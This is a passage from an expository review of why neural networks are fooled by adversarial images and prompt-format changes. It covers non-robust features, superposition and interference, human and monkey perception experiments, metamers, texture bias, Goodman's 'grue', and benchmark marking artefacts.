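Nakkiran also invented a task in which, he argued, no fragile pattern exists under any reasonable definition. Each picture is a square the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph, either all white (every pixel value +1) or all black (−1). He added random noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel value and gave 10% of the squares the wrong label. Only brightness predicts the label. A classifier that averages the pixel values would withstand any attack that moves each of them by less than 0.9.

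He trained a network on 10,000 such squares until it matched 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each pixel value by 0.01 was then enough to flip its answer on almost every test square. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

His explanation is that the network first learns the sensible rule, then memorizes the wrong labels for the rest of training. A white square labelled "black" differs from correctly labelled white squares only in its random speckle. The network can give it a different answer only if its output changes steeply over a very short distance, and an attacker can use that steepness on other squares. The effect requires both wrong labels and speckle. With no wrong labels, the network would have nothing to memorize. Mislabelled squares without speckle would be identical to correctly labelled squares of the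 same colour, so no network could tell them apart.

This is a clear counterexample to step 1 of the argument, because the network is extremely sensitive even though the only useful feature in its data is one that anyone can see.

The original team replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that such features exist and cause part of the problem. Repairing faults would therefore not eliminate adversarial examples. They also said Nakkiran's pictures fit their earlier finding that new networks learn least from the attacks that transfer least to other networks. The two sides hardly disagree about the facts, but the team conceded that fooling one network is not by itself evidence that an altered picture contains a hidden pattern.

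### Many small changes that add up

An older explanation needs neither wrong labels nor memorization. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed it in the paper with the panda. Take a classifier that multiplies each pixel value by a weight w and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by

ε · (|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_n|).

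The change to each pixel value stays at ε however large the picture is, but the sum grows with the number of pixel values, n.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Suppose every weight has a magnitude of 0.01, and the attack shifts each value by ε = 0.007, as for the panda, in whichever direction raises the score. The score then rises by about 10.5. If the score is the log-odds of the attacker's answer, the odds of that answer are multiplied by more than 30,000. Random noise of the same strength would raise some terms and lower others, typically moving the score by about 0.03. This is why a network can classify a picture correctly despite random noise and still fail against an attack that looks no stronger. Real networks aren't linear, but designers build them largely from parts that are linear over wide ranges, because those are easier to train.

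But accumulation alone doesn't make a classifier fragile. The classifier that averages the black and white squares is linear, and an attack of 0.01 per pixel value adds up across all 3,072 values there too. The attack does no harm because the image's own evidence adds up in the same way and is a hundred times larger. A linear classifier is fragile when the evidence in a typical input is small compared with the largest shift an attacker can produce. This was true in the example from Tsipras and colleagues, where each weak feature carried very little evidence.

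The linear account explains how a tiny change in the input produces a large change in the output, but not what the input change acts on. The weights could correspond to hidden patterns, familiar ones, or meaningless noise.

### Superposition, with numbers

The same arithmetic can happen inside a network, among features that people understand. A layer turns each input into a list of numbers, say 100 of them. Researchers often model a feature as a direction in the 100-dimensional space of these lists. The more strongly the feature is present, the further the list moves in that direction. At most 100 directions can all be at right angles to one another, so if the layer stores more than 100 features, some of their directions must overlap, an arrangement called superposition.

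Later layers read off feature j by measuring how far the list extends along its direction v_j. What they get is

reading of j = a_j + the sum over all other features i of a_i · (v_i · v_j),

where a_i is the strength of feature i, and v_i · v_j is the overlap between two directions (0 at right angles, 1 if they coincide). The sum at the end is interference.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to show why a network can usually store more features than it has dimensions. Three features lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so each pair overlaps by −½. If only the first is present, at strength 1, the readings are 1, −½ and −½. Many networks replace negative numbers with zero, which makes the readings exactly right. If all three are present at equal strength, they cancel, and the readings are the same as if none were present.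 Storing features this way works as long as few are present at once, which is true of ordinary photographs but not of an attacker's.

In 100 dimensions, two directions chosen at random overlap by about 0.08 on average, ignoring the sign (when the number of dimensions n is large, the average is close to √(2/(πn))). Now let an attacker shift 100 features by only a tenth of their full strength, each in whichever direction helps. The reading of some other feature moves by about

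100 × 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.8,

which is most of the way from absent to fully present. Shifting that feature directly by the same tenth would move it by only 0.1, and so, typically, would shifting the other 100 up or down at random.

When there are many more features than dimensions, arranging their directions carefully can't reduce the overlap much below that of random directions. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the total overlap, which implies a root-mean-square overlap of at least 0.095 for 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, compared with 0.1 for random directions.

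All the features in this example could be ones that people name and use, such as fur, wheels and sky. The combination "slightly more wheel, slightly less sky, and so on for a hundred items" is, in a sense, itself a strange feature that the network treats as evidence of a dog. But if the overlaps are accidental, that combination never helped to predict anything in training, so the network is sensitive to it without relying on it. The case for counting the combination as a strange feature is stronger if the overlaps follow real correlations in the data, and there is some evidence that they do.

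### What the toy models found

Most of the experimental evidence comes from toy models, tiny networks whose features the researcher chooses in advance. According to the survey, vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed in the original toy models, which Elhage and colleagues built in 2022.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended this work in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained 30 networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden numbers and then reconstruct all 100. Such a network discards most features when all of them are always present, but stores more features than it has dimensions when they are usually absent. Gorton and Lewis varied how often features were present across the networks, from always to a tenth of the time, and attacked each network with changes a tenth the size of the average input. The more features a network stored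 per dimension, the more the attack damaged its reconstruction. With the attack method from 2022, the correlation was about 0.99.

The one dip occurred where networks stored features in pairs that point in opposite directions. One feature in a pair pushes the other's reading below zero, and the network resets that reading to zero, so the interference does little harm.

They then tested causation in the other direction by training networks on an even mix of clean and attacked inputs. These networks stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair they compared closely, the ordinary network had about twice the average interference of the robust one.

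Gorton and Lewis's evidence from ResNet18, a real image classifier, is less direct because nobody knows its true features. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. The approximation was more accurate for adversarially trained classifiers, which they took as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage, the average number of active directions rose from 126 on clean pictures to 351 under a many-step attack, but only to 128 under a one-step attack.

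Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't directly change superposition in a real network, so they can't tell how much of the problem it causes. Shi and colleagues add that other differences between robust and ordinary networks might make the rewriting easier. They also report that *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), which counts features by a different method, found that adversarial training raised the number of features on simple tasks when the network had spare capacity, but lowered it on hard tasks or in small networks. This seems to conflict with the idea that robustness always means less packing.

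In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested the mechanism more exactly. In their invented task, an input contains separate pieces of evidence for each of several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most total evidence. The network must pass this evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. Since the rule is known, the researchers could recompute the right answer after every attack and count only real mistakes.

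For a linear network they could also work out the best possible attack in advance. To move the answer from class j to class k, the attacker should change each piece of evidence in proportion to

v_i · (w_k − w_j),

where v_i is the direction in which the network stores that piece and w_j and w_k are the directions from which it reads the two classes. If every class had its own perpendicular direction, evidence for a third class would score zero here and the attacker would leave it alone. With overlap, the best attack on "cat versus dog" also adjusts the evidence for trucks. Attacks found by ordinary gradient search agreed closely with the formula. Their cosine similarity to it, where 1 means the same direction, was between 0.92 and 0.97. Every feature in this task is plain evidence for a named class, and the attacks looked arbitrary all the same.

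### Does robust training throw out the hidden patterns?

The hidden-pattern account and the superposition account could both be true. Elimadi (2026) tries to combine them in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposing that adversarial training makes a network abandon its fragile features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less.

He used the same toy networks as Gorton and Lewis and found that adversarially trained ones dropped more features than ordinary ones over the range of settings he chose. The dropped features generally had more harmful interference. He then made 30 of the 100 features strong (multiplied by 6) and the other 70 weak (multiplied by 0.2), and called the weak ones non-robust. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 at all four settings, while ordinary training dropped none at two of them.

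The match is striking, but the setup nearly guaranteed it. Elimadi scaled the attack to the average size of the whole input, which the strong features dominate. His method makes the attack roughly 1 or more, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. A network trained against such attacks gains little by keeping features several times smaller than the attack. These weak features also differ from the fragile patterns in photographs because nothing in the task makes them predict a label. Elimadi acknowledges that his version is only an approximation.

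The finding about interference is less well supported. His printed formula compares the 20 hidden units with one another, not the 100 features. By his definition, a dropped feature has almost no length, so its direction may mean very little. The general idea is plausible but still needs to be tested in a network that classifies real pictures.

### Do readable neurons count against interference?

Researchers first proposed superposition to explain why single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Several findings from 2026 suggest that neurons are more specific than they seemed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a language model's activity can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the directions from sparse autoencoders.

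In October, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and withdrew a well-known claim of his own. In 2019, he and Chris Olah had found a circuit in the image network InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and they interpreted this as superposition. He now attributes the messiness of InceptionV1's late layers to its architecture. With ordinary improvements to the design, and no change in size or training data, he finds 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activity separately.

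*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, Anthropic) examines what neurons contribute to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" to the output both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel of John, though the two topics look unrelated. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

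These results weaken part of the superposition account. If Cammarata is right, an image network with too little capacity represents coarser concepts (one neuron for all cars) instead of combining unrelated ones as the toy models do. Gorton and Lewis's reading of ResNet18 would then have less support from the toy models. One test would be to attack Cammarata's tidier InceptionV1 and see whether it is harder to fool than the original.

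But interference can arise even when every neuron has a clear job. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that each neuron in a language model adds one fixed vector, scaled by its activity, to a running list of numbers that all the layers share. Two neurons with clear jobs can add vectors that overlap. Stevinson and colleagues note that in Llama 3 8B, this list has 4,096 numbers, and the model must read from it a score for each of more than 128,000 tokens. The model reads each score along its own direction, and with so many more tokens than numbers, those directions have to overlap, whatever the neurons do.

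The neuron studies also measured ordinary inputs, whereas an attacker searches for unusual ones. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model raised its loss by only 2.9%. (Owen Lewis co-wrote both this paper and the superposition paper.) That average over normal text doesn't rule out an attacker lining up thousands of weak activations that normally cancel. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. More active neurons could give an attacker more small effects to combine, though nobody has shown that this makes the larger models more fragile.

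If anything, readable neurons make it harder to infer alien features from fragility, because a network could consist mostly of parts that people can describe and still fail badly when many of them change slightly.

### Telling the explanations apart

An attack that fails on separately trained networks almost certainly exploits a fault in one of them. Transfer is weaker evidence that an attack exploits a real pattern, because interference can transfer too. Stevinson and colleagues trained pairs of networks on three versions of their invented task. When the pieces of evidence were independent of each other, each network arranged its features differently, and attacks on one fooled the other only 5% of the time. When evidence for certain pairs of classes occurred together, the rate was 33%. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks arranged their features in nearly the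 same way, and 98% of attacks transferred. So attacks may transfer because the networks share a pattern of overlaps among familiar features, and transfer doesn't prove that they have found the same hidden pattern.

Retraining is a better test. Gorton and Lewis suggest that interference could also explain why networks learn from mislabelled adversarial pictures, since the alterations contain mixtures of useful features, but they didn't test this. The suggestion is reasonable for random targets, for the same reason that Goh's leakage objection is. But interference among robust, familiar features doesn't easily explain the 43.7% accuracy with fixed targets, because a network learning from those features should have learned the wrong rule.

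Crawford and colleagues found two further signs that faults and shared features are different weaknesses. First, they applied the slight flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training to adversarial pictures. The network kept its wrong answer on ordinary adversarial pictures 95% of the time, but went back to the right answer on 86% of the non-transferring kind. Second, they tried a training method that favours parameters whose close neighbours also have low loss, which discourages the steepness seen in the black and white squares. Under attacks of 1/255, the share of successful alterations that barely affected other networks fell from 64% to 28%. But an attacker needed no larger a change than before to move the features that networks share, whereas adversarial training made the necessary change about four times larger.

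Altering the data or the network can also help identify the source of the fragility. If it comes from a hidden pattern, it should persist as long as the pattern stays in the data and the network uses it. Correcting the labels of the black and white squares would remove the cause of the fragility without changing anything that predicts the answer, so dependence on the dataset alone doesn't indicate a hidden pattern. If the fragility comes from overlap, widening the layer should remove it with no change to the data. This happened in Stevinson and colleagues' invented task, where all 1,000 attempted attacks failed once the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes.

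The result was different on real photographs. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer before the output of image classifiers and checked whether the overlaps between class directions predicted which classes an attack would disturb. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Yet the wider networks were still easy to fool, as Shi and colleagues point out, so overlap between class directions can't be the main reason they are fragile. Overlap in earlier layers might be, but measuring it would require knowing what the features there are.

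## Do people respond to the same features?

Ilyas and colleagues assumed that people make no use of the faint patterns that image classifiers use. Step 2 of the argument, which goes from a feature that a model relies on to one that people don't use, depends on that assumption. Other researchers have tested it, some before Ilyas and colleagues published, by showing altered pictures to people and, in one experiment, to a monkey. People are slightly sensitive to some of the same alterations, though much less than the networks are.

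### Faint alterations sway people a little

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues ran the first such experiment in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They couldn't compute a gradient through a human brain, so they searched for alterations that fooled ten networks at once. They put a layer in front of each network that blurred the picture towards its edges, roughly as the eye does. They then showed the pictures to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by bursts of random noise, and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

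An alteration could cause mistakes just by making a picture messier. To control for this, the researchers also turned each alteration upside down before adding it, which left nearly all of the networks' answers unchanged. People made more mistakes when the alteration was the right way up than when it was upside down. In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" or "dog" for an airplane altered towards "dog". They picked the attacker's target more often than chance for all three pairs of classes.

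These alterations were visible on the screen, changing pixel values by up to 32 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image (40 when neither answer was correct). Most of the pictures didn't fool viewers who had unlimited time. The experiment therefore shows that the alterations influence people who only glance at a picture, but it doesn't show that people respond to changes they can't see.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), by a team with many of the same members, came closer to testing that. It used changes of only 2 to 16 steps and let people look for as long as they liked. Participants saw two altered copies of the same photograph. For example, one copy of an omelette might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and participants had to say which looked more like a cat. In other blocks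 they were asked which looked more like a truck, so a general preference for one copy couldn't explain the answers.

When no pixel value changed by more than two steps, people chose the networks' favoured copy 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A network that the researchers hadn't used to make the alterations chose it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people was tiny, but it grew with the size of the change and is unlikely to be a fluke, since each experiment had nearly 400 participants.

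It is also unclear what people were responding to. In a follow-up, participants compared alterations from two kinds of network. One was convolutional, meaning it slides small filters across the picture, and the other used self-attention, which lets distant parts of the picture influence each other directly. People preferred the self-attention network's alterations, and their preferences tended to follow the amount of edge-like structure in each one. Some of the effect may therefore come from faint ordinary contours, much like the leak of visible features that Goh worried about. The experiment shows that people aren't blind to these alterations, but it can't show that they use fragile patterns when they aren't forced to choose.

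### Can people guess what the machine said?

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told people that a machine had labelled some pictures and mostly asked them to guess the labels. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", abstract patterns that a network labels with high confidence as a bagel or a pinwheel. Across eight experiments with about 1,800 people, most participants matched the machine more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a surprisingly good guide to a network's mistakes.

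Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found much less agreement. The original measure counted how many people beat chance, however narrowly. With 48 labels and 48 pictures, two matches were enough. By that standard, about 45% of a blindfolded group would count as agreeing with the machine. The average share of pictures on which people and networks agreed looks quite different:

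| Task | People who beat chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Images like television static, eight to choose from | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
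| Photographs altered in one corner | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own. One picture contained a glowing orange curve, which a network called a volcano. The researchers gave people the alternatives "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which also fit an orange curve. Over ten such pictures, people's agreement with the network fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5% with these closer ones, where chance was 25%. The network had been over 99% confident when choosing among a thousand labels. On static-like images that the researchers generated, people agreed with the networks no more often than chance.

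So the same orange curve can narrow the options a little for people and be enough to determine a network's label. Zhou and Firestone suggest a reason for this difference. People distinguish between looking like a bagel and appearing to be one, but a classifier has to pick a label from its list and has no way to indicate that a picture only resembles a bagel. Neither study provides much evidence about imperceptible changes, and Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could find the gibbon in the altered panda.

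### Sensitive neurons and nearby pictures

A change to an image may affect people's brains even if they don't report seeing it. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) looked for such effects in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that supports object recognition. They recorded from 21 sites while the monkey looked at photographs, and fitted a network to predict the responses. They then searched for small alterations to the photographs that should change the network's predictions most, showed the altered photographs to the monkey, and refitted the network to the new recordings. The attacks grew stronger as they repeated this over six days.

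Even the smallest alterations changed how the neurons responded. These alterations had a size of 1, on the same measure as the attacks on CIFAR-10, which is a smaller change than turning one black pixel white. Human volunteers who saw the original and altered pictures in quick succession were right about whether they differed only 51% of the time, about what guessing gives. An alteration slightly larger than 2.5 was enough, on average, to make a site respond as strongly to a picture from the category it normally responds to least as to one from the category it responds to most.

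The sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained ones. Since Guo and colleagues could attack the neurons only through an imperfect model of them, the true sensitivity may be higher. They didn't test what the monkey perceived. Its brain may correct errors in individual neurons when it combines signals from many of them, or its recognition may be more fragile than researchers thought. And since they designed the alterations for those neurons, the result shows that biological vision has sensitivities of its own, but not that it shares a network's fragile features.

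Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested human perception with larger changes. They used ordinary and adversarially trained networks to alter photographs, then showed each one to people for 200 milliseconds and asked which of nine kinds of animal they saw. The changes had a size of up to 30, which would shift each pixel value by about 20 out of 255 if spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Random noise of that size doesn't disturb human recognition, and two unrelated photographs typically differ by about 130.

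At size 30, changes designed with an adversarially trained network made people stop naming the original animal about 90% of the time. When the changes were aimed at a particular animal, people named it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Changes designed with an ordinary network had no targeted effect on people. Blending in a photograph of the target animal, within the same size limit, didn't work either.

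But these changes may have drawn a faint dog into the picture rather than fooled people, in which case they are not irrelevant to humans. Guo and colleagues, who included two of the same researchers, had noted a year earlier that anyone can fool people with changes above size 20 by pasting in a target object. Blending doesn't fully answer this objection, because it spreads the change thinly over the whole picture, while pasting concentrates it.

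Either way, changes that redirect an adversarially trained network also tend to redirect people, which is good evidence that they share features. The ordinary network's changes failed to redirect people, which is evidence that it uses features people use little or not at all. That failure needn't conflict with the 52% result, because choosing between two nearly identical pictures can reveal a bias too weak to change what someone calls a single picture. The experiment can't rule out alien features in adversarially trained networks, and people needed changes about twice as large as such a network did.

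*Ironing Out the Squiggles* takes these pictures as a clue that better training could remove the strange gaps in what networks learn. A commenter there objected that adversarial training may only make a network give less weight to certain features, without fixing the underlying problem.

### Images that only the model recognizes

Adversarial examples reveal changes that affect a network but not a person. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for changes that affect a person but not a network. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activity in a network as an ordinary photograph does. The term comes from research on colour, where metamers are physically different lights that look the same.

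To make one, the researchers recorded a network's activity at a chosen layer while it processed a photograph. They then started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the activity at that layer nearly matched the recording. They also checked that the network gave the same final answer for both images. If the network discards only information that people also discard, a person should still recognize the object in the new image.

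People could recognize most metamers made from early layers. With the last layers, their accuracy fell almost to chance over 16 categories, and many of the images looked like noise. This happened with ten image networks, including five pretrained on larger datasets, as well as with networks trained without labels and two that recognized spoken words. Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognize, but they were still much harder to recognize than photographs. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not reliably produce more recognizable metamers, which gives the commenter's objection some support.

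These results are the strongest evidence here of a deep difference between people and networks, because people can see a metamer clearly and still can't tell what it is supposed to be. But a metamer only shows what a network doesn't need, and doesn't identify the features it relies on in ordinary photographs. Metamers that people failed to recognize also tended to be unrecognizable to other networks. Much of the difference therefore seems to come from quirks of individual networks rather than from a way of seeing that only machines share.

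### Texture, shape and newer models

People see texture easily but mostly ignore it when they name objects. The usual test combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an airplane covered in elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) reports a shape bias of about 96% for adults and 90% for four-year-olds. Networks typically score between 20% and 40%.

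More data and larger models haven't closed this gap by themselves. None of the models Lu and colleagues compared, including multimodal ones that process both images and text, had as strong a shape bias as a much smaller network that they trained differently. They also tested models on pictures of scenes whose parts together form a large, simple shape. Asked to find the shape, GPT-4o named it 15% of the time, Gemini 2.0 Flash 21% and Llama 4 Scout 12%. These three models are from 2024 or 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

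Lu and colleagues' own method imitates how children's eyesight develops. The training images start out blurred, with weak contrast and colour, and gradually become sharper and more vivid. On a dataset of 1.5 million images, this raised shape bias from 34% to 70%, with slightly better accuracy than ordinary training. A stronger version reached a shape bias of 90%. Contrast mattered more than blur. Lu and colleagues also report higher resistance to adversarial attacks.

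*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image networks still favour texture, but that language guidance during training also shifts them towards shape. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026), which compares how people and multimodal models apply new words, likewise describes texture bias as varying with architecture, training and language input. Texture bias therefore doesn't seem to be a fixed property of machine vision.

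These scores should be treated with some caution, though. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that removing texture from the background of the test pictures raised a network's shape bias about as much as special training did, even though the network hadn't become any better at recognizing shapes. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) found that even people often disagreed about the textures in the standard test. Their agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it rose to 0.80 with clearer pictures.

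Fixing a network's texture bias doesn't remove all the other differences between its vision and ours. Training on pictures with scrambled textures makes networks rely more on shape, but Feather and colleagues found that these networks' metamers were just as hard for people to recognize.

The findings on adversarial images are similar. Veerabadran and colleagues cite studies in which larger training sets made networks more resistant to attack. They also note that some networks now outperform people on images with certain kinds of noise, though the networks' mistakes still differ from people's. None of the experiments described here tested a 2026 multimodal assistant and a group of people on the same imperceptible alterations, so they don't show how much the two now differ.

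### Green, grue and lens flares

Suppose a network relies on a pattern that predicts well but that people can't perceive. Is the pattern a real property of cats that human vision misses? *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) connects this question to an old puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman.

Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before some time t or blue after it. If t lies in the future, every green emerald that anyone has examined is also grue. The evidence so far fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two imply different colors for emeralds after t, and nobody expects those to be blue. The definition of "grue" mentions a time, but this isn't enough to reject it, because whether a definition mentions a time depends on which words a person starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue before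 t and green after it. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue before t and bleen afterwards". Goodman concluded that the only reason to prefer "green" is that people's habits of classification already depend on it, which might be a historical accident.

W. V. Quine argued that evolution shaped human senses to notice similarities that helped people's ancestors survive, so there is some reason to trust the categories that seem natural. But his defence was practical. He didn't show that categories that seem unnatural must fail, and he expected mature sciences to outgrow the human sense of similarity.

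A neural network has no such ancestry. Buckner suggests that its features could be a different starting point for prediction that evolution happened not to give us. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see striking contrasts in plumage that looks dull to most people. Those contrasts are real and matter a great deal to the birds. So if a pattern seems bizarre to people, that is weak evidence that it isn't real.

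Predictive success isn't enough to vindicate it either. A lens flare in a photograph shows roughly where the light source was and how bright it was, but the flare comes from light interacting with the camera lens. Buckner calls such things artifacts. They carry information, unlike random noise, but they are not properties of the scene itself. A network's fragile features might be like the bird's colours or like the flare, and we would expect high accuracy on new photographs in either case.

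He proposes tracing which design choices produce which features, checking whether quite different methods find the same ones, and intervening to see what a feature controls. The evidence on the second test is mixed so far. Networks of several designs learned from the same altered pictures, but Li and colleagues found that fragile features rarely carried over between different kinds of training. This suggests the fragile features are artefacts of the training, like lens flare, rather than properties of the objects, like colour. For the third test, a researcher could photograph the same cats with another camera and see whether the pattern disappears, which would mean the camera had produced it.

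Buckner also warns that what counts as an artifact depends on one's purpose, since a film director may add lens flares deliberately. Both artifacts and real regularities could be alien to people, but the difference matters for generalization because a real regularity in cats should still hold when the camera changes, while an artifact may no longer predict anything.

### Is the difference in the eyes or in the concepts?

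People and networks may have much the same concept of a cat but receive different information about it. Zhou and Firestone raise this objection about the panda. Human eyes have limited sharpness and contrast, while a network receives exact numbers, sometimes with changes too small to alter any pixel on a monitor. If this explains the gap, adversarial images reveal a difference in eyesight, and step 2 supports only a mild conclusion.

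Dujmović and colleagues reply that many attacks use changes anyone can see, such as a new colour or an unusual pose. The objection fails for these attacks and for texture bias, which also involves visible features.

The evidence on imperceptible changes is more divided. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) reports that adding random variation to a network's responses, like that of biological neurons, makes it less vulnerable to attack. This suggests low-level processing accounts for some of the gap. Yet the monkey's neurons responded to changes that human volunteers could barely detect, if at all. If human vision works similarly, the eye passes on at least some of this information and the brain later discards it.

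Feather and colleagues compared two modified versions of the same image network that were about equally hard to attack. One began with a stage modelled on the primate primary visual cortex, and the other filtered out fine detail before shrinking its internal images. People recognized the second network's metamers much more easily. More human-like early processing can therefore make a network robust without making its later stages discard the same information people do.

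The developmental training makes it harder to separate sensory differences from differences in what is learned. Lu and colleagues restricted what their networks saw during training but tested them on sharp, full-colour pictures. The networks still mostly went by shape, even with all the fine detail available. The restriction had changed which features they learned to use, so even if the differences between people and networks were purely sensory in origin, their concepts might still not match.

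Two experiments would help show whether the gap between people and networks is sensory. The first is to give a network the limits of human eyesight during both training and testing, then see whether its remaining mistakes and its metamers make sense to people. If they do, the gap was mostly sensory. The second is to amplify the fragile patterns until people can see them, then train people with feedback to sort pictures by them. Zhou and Firestone saw some improvement with practice on static-like images, but all eight images stayed on screen throughout, so participants could have been ruling out ones they had already used. If trained people could tell cats from deer by the amplified patterns alone, including in new photographs, then they were able to understand the patterns and had only been unable to see them.

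## What does prompt sensitivity show about language models?

Prompt experiments avoid one problem with image experiments. Anyone can see a missing colon, so a difference in visual perception can't explain why a model reacts to it and a person doesn't. But a drop in measured accuracy doesn't always mean a model's answers changed, and a changed answer doesn't show which feature of the prompt caused the change.

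### Colons, spaces and capital letters

In an early, much-quoted study, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested how prompt formatting affects language models. Each prompt contained an instruction, one or five solved examples, and a new item to solve, in a simple layout such as "Passage: … Answer: …". They kept the words, examples and order fixed and changed only the separators after the labels (a colon, a dash, a line break), the spacing, the capitalization of the labels and the list numbering style.

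For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they drew ten formats at random and subtracted the worst accuracy from the best. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap they highlight is 76 points, for Meta's open model LLaMA-2-13B. In a wider search over 320 formats, a compressed version of the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 had a gap of 87.6 points. In a similar search, GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.2.

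One task was to sort short passages by the kind of stereotype they contained. Deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

The better of two prompt formats for one model was often the worse one for another. The same format did better on both LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B in 57.5% of pairs, and on both LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B in 55.9%, where chance would give 50%. Even for Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, the figure was only 61.1%.

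Models' agreement on which formats work better is close to chance, which suggests that most of the effect comes from quirks of each model. If colons carried real information about the right answer, models trained on similar text should tend to learn it and do well with the same formats. Adversarial images, by contrast, often fool networks that weren't used to make them. The true agreement between models may be higher than the figures suggest, though. When the best and worst of ten formats are 7.5 points apart, two formats picked at random differ by only about three points, so luck in the choice of test items could reverse which format scores higher in some pairs.

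Sclar and colleagues also changed one element of a format, then another, and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. This should happen about half the time if the effects of the changes simply add up. It happened about 33% of the time, the rate expected if the three accuracies were unrelated. Noise from testing each format on only 250 items would also push the rate toward 33%, but there is little sign of a stable rule such as "colons help".

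### How much of it was the marking?

Suppose the right answer to a question is B, carbon dioxide, and a marking program accepts only replies that begin with "B". The model passes if the prompt requests a single letter and it writes "B", but fails if the prompt asks which option is correct and it writes "The answer is B". If the model knows the answers to 90 of 100 questions, and the second wording leads it to write a full sentence for 60 of those, its score falls from 90% to 30%, although it gave the same answers.

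Many benchmarks count whichever of "A", "B", "C" and "D" has the highest probability as the next token as the model's answer, instead of using its reply. If the model was about to begin its reply with "The", all four probabilities are small, and the most likely letter may not match the option the reply would have named.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (*Flaw or Artifact?*, 2025) argued that marking of this kind explains much of the reported sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each. They marked the replies both with the usual rigid methods, where these existed, and with another language model, which judged whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer.

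On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, rigid marking put the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 anywhere from 25% to 90%, depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 points, and with the judge it fell to 0.5. (The paper gives the range under the judge as 17 points, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation over twelve templates. It is probably a slip for 1.7.)

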